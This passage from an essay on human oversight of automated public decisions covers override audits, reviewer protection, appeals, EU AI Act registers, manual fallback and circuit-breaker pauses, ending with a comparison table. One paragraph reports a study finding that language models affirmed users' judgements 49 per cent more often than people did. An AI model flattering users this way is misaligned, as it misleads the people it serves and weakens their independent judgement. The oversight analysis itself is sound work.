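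Written reasons for overrides make the audit more useful because they show what kind of fault the reviewer thought she had found. Requiring them can also discourage overrides if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a page of writing. An agency could remove that imbalance by asking reviewers for two sentences on every override and on an equal number of randomly chosen agreements.

The EDPS also describes an approach by the legal scholar Johann Laux called institutionalised distrust, which assumes that overseers will sometimes be wrong, biased or self-interested. To guard against this, organisations would involve several people in important decisions, publish the results of tests on their own oversight, and rotate auditors so that they do not grow too close to the people they check. Laux accepts that this would not eliminate risk. The EDPS adds that the approach may not work where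 a whole organisation shares the same bias.

### Time and protection for reviewers

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they could get. Advisers had the authority to change a category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

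McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, likewise says that companies preparing for the AI Act penalise the person the law relies on. This is an opinion piece, but the Polish case shows that the danger is real. An employer can reduce it by promising not to penalise anyone for an override made in good faith, and by leaving override rates out of performance reviews. Such a promise is easy to make but hard to enforce, since a manager can find another reason to pass someone over for promotion.

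Giving reviewers enough time is far more expensive. Reviewing 10,000 claims a month at six minutes each takes 1,000 hours, or about eight people. At 20 minutes each, it takes over 3,300 hours, or about 26 people. Few agencies that bought software to save money will hire 18 more people. An agency is more likely to give reviewers enough time if it sends them only the claims on which the software is known to be unreliable.

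### The people around the reviewer

Most of these measures treat oversight as an interaction between one person and one machine. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) argues that oversight depends more on relationships between people: among the professionals who use a system, between them and its developers, and between them and the people whose cases they decide. On this view, reviewers develop and maintain their expertise by dealing with others, rather than bringing a fixed skill to the task.

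The software can damage these relationships. A caseworker who gets a confident answer from a machine has less reason to ask a colleague, who might have disagreed. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did, and users preferred the more flattering models. The study concerned chatbots in general, so it is only indirect evidence about professionals reviewing benefit claims or scans.

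The point about developers is easier to apply. In the housing agency, the contractor knew about the outdated address register but the caseworkers did not. A monthly meeting at which caseworkers brought their ten strangest files might have been enough, without a better screen or more training. Banks offers a theory rather than a trial, and nobody has measured how many errors such meetings would prevent, but trying them would take little time.

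### Appeals, registers and reserved decisions

An appeal brings in the person who knows most about the case and has the strongest motive to find the mistake. But few people appeal, and an agency can correct one result without fixing the underlying fault, as Australia's welfare department did each time it lost a Robodebt case. A law could require the agency to search for everyone else affected whenever an appeal exposes a general fault. The law could also suspend repayment demands during an appeal, so that people do not lose their homes while they wait. The agency would then bear the cost of delay, including some debts it never recovers.

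People cannot challenge software that they do not know exists. Article 26 of the EU AI Act forbids public authorities to use a high-risk system that is missing from an EU database. Entries on policing and migration go into a section that the public cannot see. Providers who decide that a system with a sensitive use is not high-risk must still register it, but the 2026 amendments cut the details they have to give. A register helps journalists and lawyers ask questions, and it would help them more if each entry stated how often staff override the system and how many appeals succeed. There is little evidence so far on whether registers change what agencies do.

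Legislators can also reserve some decisions to people. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, police may not rely solely on software that identifies people in recorded footage when making a decision that harms someone's legal position. The word "solely" makes the rule hard to apply, because it is difficult to tell whether a person was really involved in a decision or only signed it. People are more likely to make the decision themselves if the software supplies evidence without recommending an outcome. However, human decisions are slower and less consistent, and sometimes less accurate.

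An agency can save staff time by letting software approve claims and reserving only refusals for people. If the software approves 8,000 of 10,000 claims by itself, staff have 2,000 left to examine. But they will know that the software approved none of these, which may make them suspicious from the start. To counter this, the agency could mix in a few hundred claims that the software would have approved, without saying which.

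The EDPS argues that no form of review is enough for systems that violate fundamental rights, and that governments should prohibit them. It would reject the use of emotion recognition in recruitment outright.

### Being able to switch it off

An organisation can stop an automated system in practice only if it can manage without it. Suppose an agency discovers a serious fault in software that handles 10,000 claims a week, but its remaining staff can process only 1,000 by hand. Stopping the software would leave 9,000 claims a week undecided, so managers will be tempted to keep it running. Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for a stop that leaves the system "in a safe state". The meaning is fairly clear for a lift, but for a benefits system it probably means that the agency continues existing payments and delays new refusals and debts.

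An agency could send 5 per cent of its claims, chosen at random, to staff who decide them without the software. Deciding these 500 cases a week would keep the staff in practice and let the agency compare their results with the software's on similar cases. The agency would still need temporary workers or simpler emergency rules to cope with a long outage. The best-known warning comes from aviation, where the pilots of Air France Flight 447 had too little training in flying by hand at altitude. There is much less evidence from office work, and the Polish colonoscopy study does not show how quickly people lose skills.

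### Automatic pauses: the example of circuit breakers

Stock exchanges have had to control trading systems that act faster than people can review their actions. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9 per cent, and regained most of the loss before trading closed. Federal regulators later reported that one investment company had used a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling rate by trading volume, without regard to price. High-speed traders passed the contracts back and forth, which increased the volume, so the program sold even faster.

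The Chicago exchange's software then halted trading in that contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover. Many individual shares had no such protection, and some briefly sold for a cent.

American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of 1987, but the 2010 fall was too small to trigger them. The present thresholds date from 2013. If the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. A 13 per cent fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20 per cent fall ends it for the day. The two 15-minute halts do not apply late in the afternoon. A separate rule pauses trading in a single share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds.

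Nobody approves individual trades under this system. People set thresholds in advance, and software pauses trading when one is crossed. The pause gives supervisors time they would otherwise lack to find out whether prices are falling because of bad news or a faulty program, and to withdraw orders.

The evidence on circuit breakers is encouraging but mixed. The US market-wide breaker tripped four times in March 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, and trading resumed each time, though nobody knows what would have happened without it. China introduced a breaker in January 2016 with thresholds of 5 and 7 per cent, so close together that investors may have rushed to sell before the second one shut the market. It ended trading early on two of its first four days, and regulators then abandoned it.

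A welfare agency could use the same idea. Suppose it normally refuses 200 of 1,000 claims a day. If claims were independent, chance alone would push refusals above 240 on roughly one day in a thousand. Once the day's total passed 240, the agency's software could hold all further refusals until someone had examined a sample. Real claims vary more, for example after a factory closes, so the agency would need to set the limit from its own records.

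Such a breaker reacts to sudden changes, so it would miss a fault present from the start, such as an address register that was always out of date. It can also fail if the people who restart the system wanted the change. Robodebt's surge in notices would have tripped any sensible limit, but its managers had planned the increase and would have switched the system back on. The power to restart should therefore belong to somebody outside the program, such as an ombudsman or an independent auditor.

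### The measures compared

| Measure | Condition of control it restores | Main cost | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to override or stop (Article 14) | Causal power | Less consistent results, and new errors if staff override badly | Mixed: helps when reviewers know something the software does not |
| Awareness of automation bias | Self-control | Training time | Weak: trained doctors still followed wrong advice |
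| Two separate checks | Self-control, by making one person's lapse less decisive | Twice the staff time, and more correct matches rejected | Sound in principle, but depends on independent judgement |
| Testing oversight before use | Epistemic access for the institution | Delay, and old cases with known answers | Good reasons from experiments, but no record yet as a legal requirement |
| Reasoned overrides with audits of both overrides and agreements | Epistemic access for the institution | Expert time | Strong as a way to measure errors; untested as a way to reduce them |
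| More time per case | Self-control and epistemic access | Many more staff, or fewer cases reviewed | Weak alone; better when there is something to look up |
| Protection from penalties | Causal power and fitting intentions | Little money, but hard to enforce | Moderate: Polish job centres show the harm of its absence |
| Contact with colleagues, developers and affected people | Epistemic access | Regular meetings | Mostly theoretical |
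| Appeals that trigger a search for similar cases | Contestability, and epistemic access for the institution | Reviewers, delayed recovery of debts | Good for people who appeal; untested for the wider search |
| Public registers | Contestability | Paperwork, and some loss of secrecy | Little direct evidence |
| Decisions reserved to humans | Causal power and a person who can answer for the result | Slower, less consistent and sometimes less accurate decisions | Depends on the task: harmful where the machine is clearly better |
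| Staff who can work manually | Causal power, by making a shutdown possible | Permanent spare capacity | Good in aviation, thin elsewhere |
| Automatic pauses | Time to regain causal power and epistemic access | False alarms and interrupted service | Encouraging in stock markets; untested in welfare |
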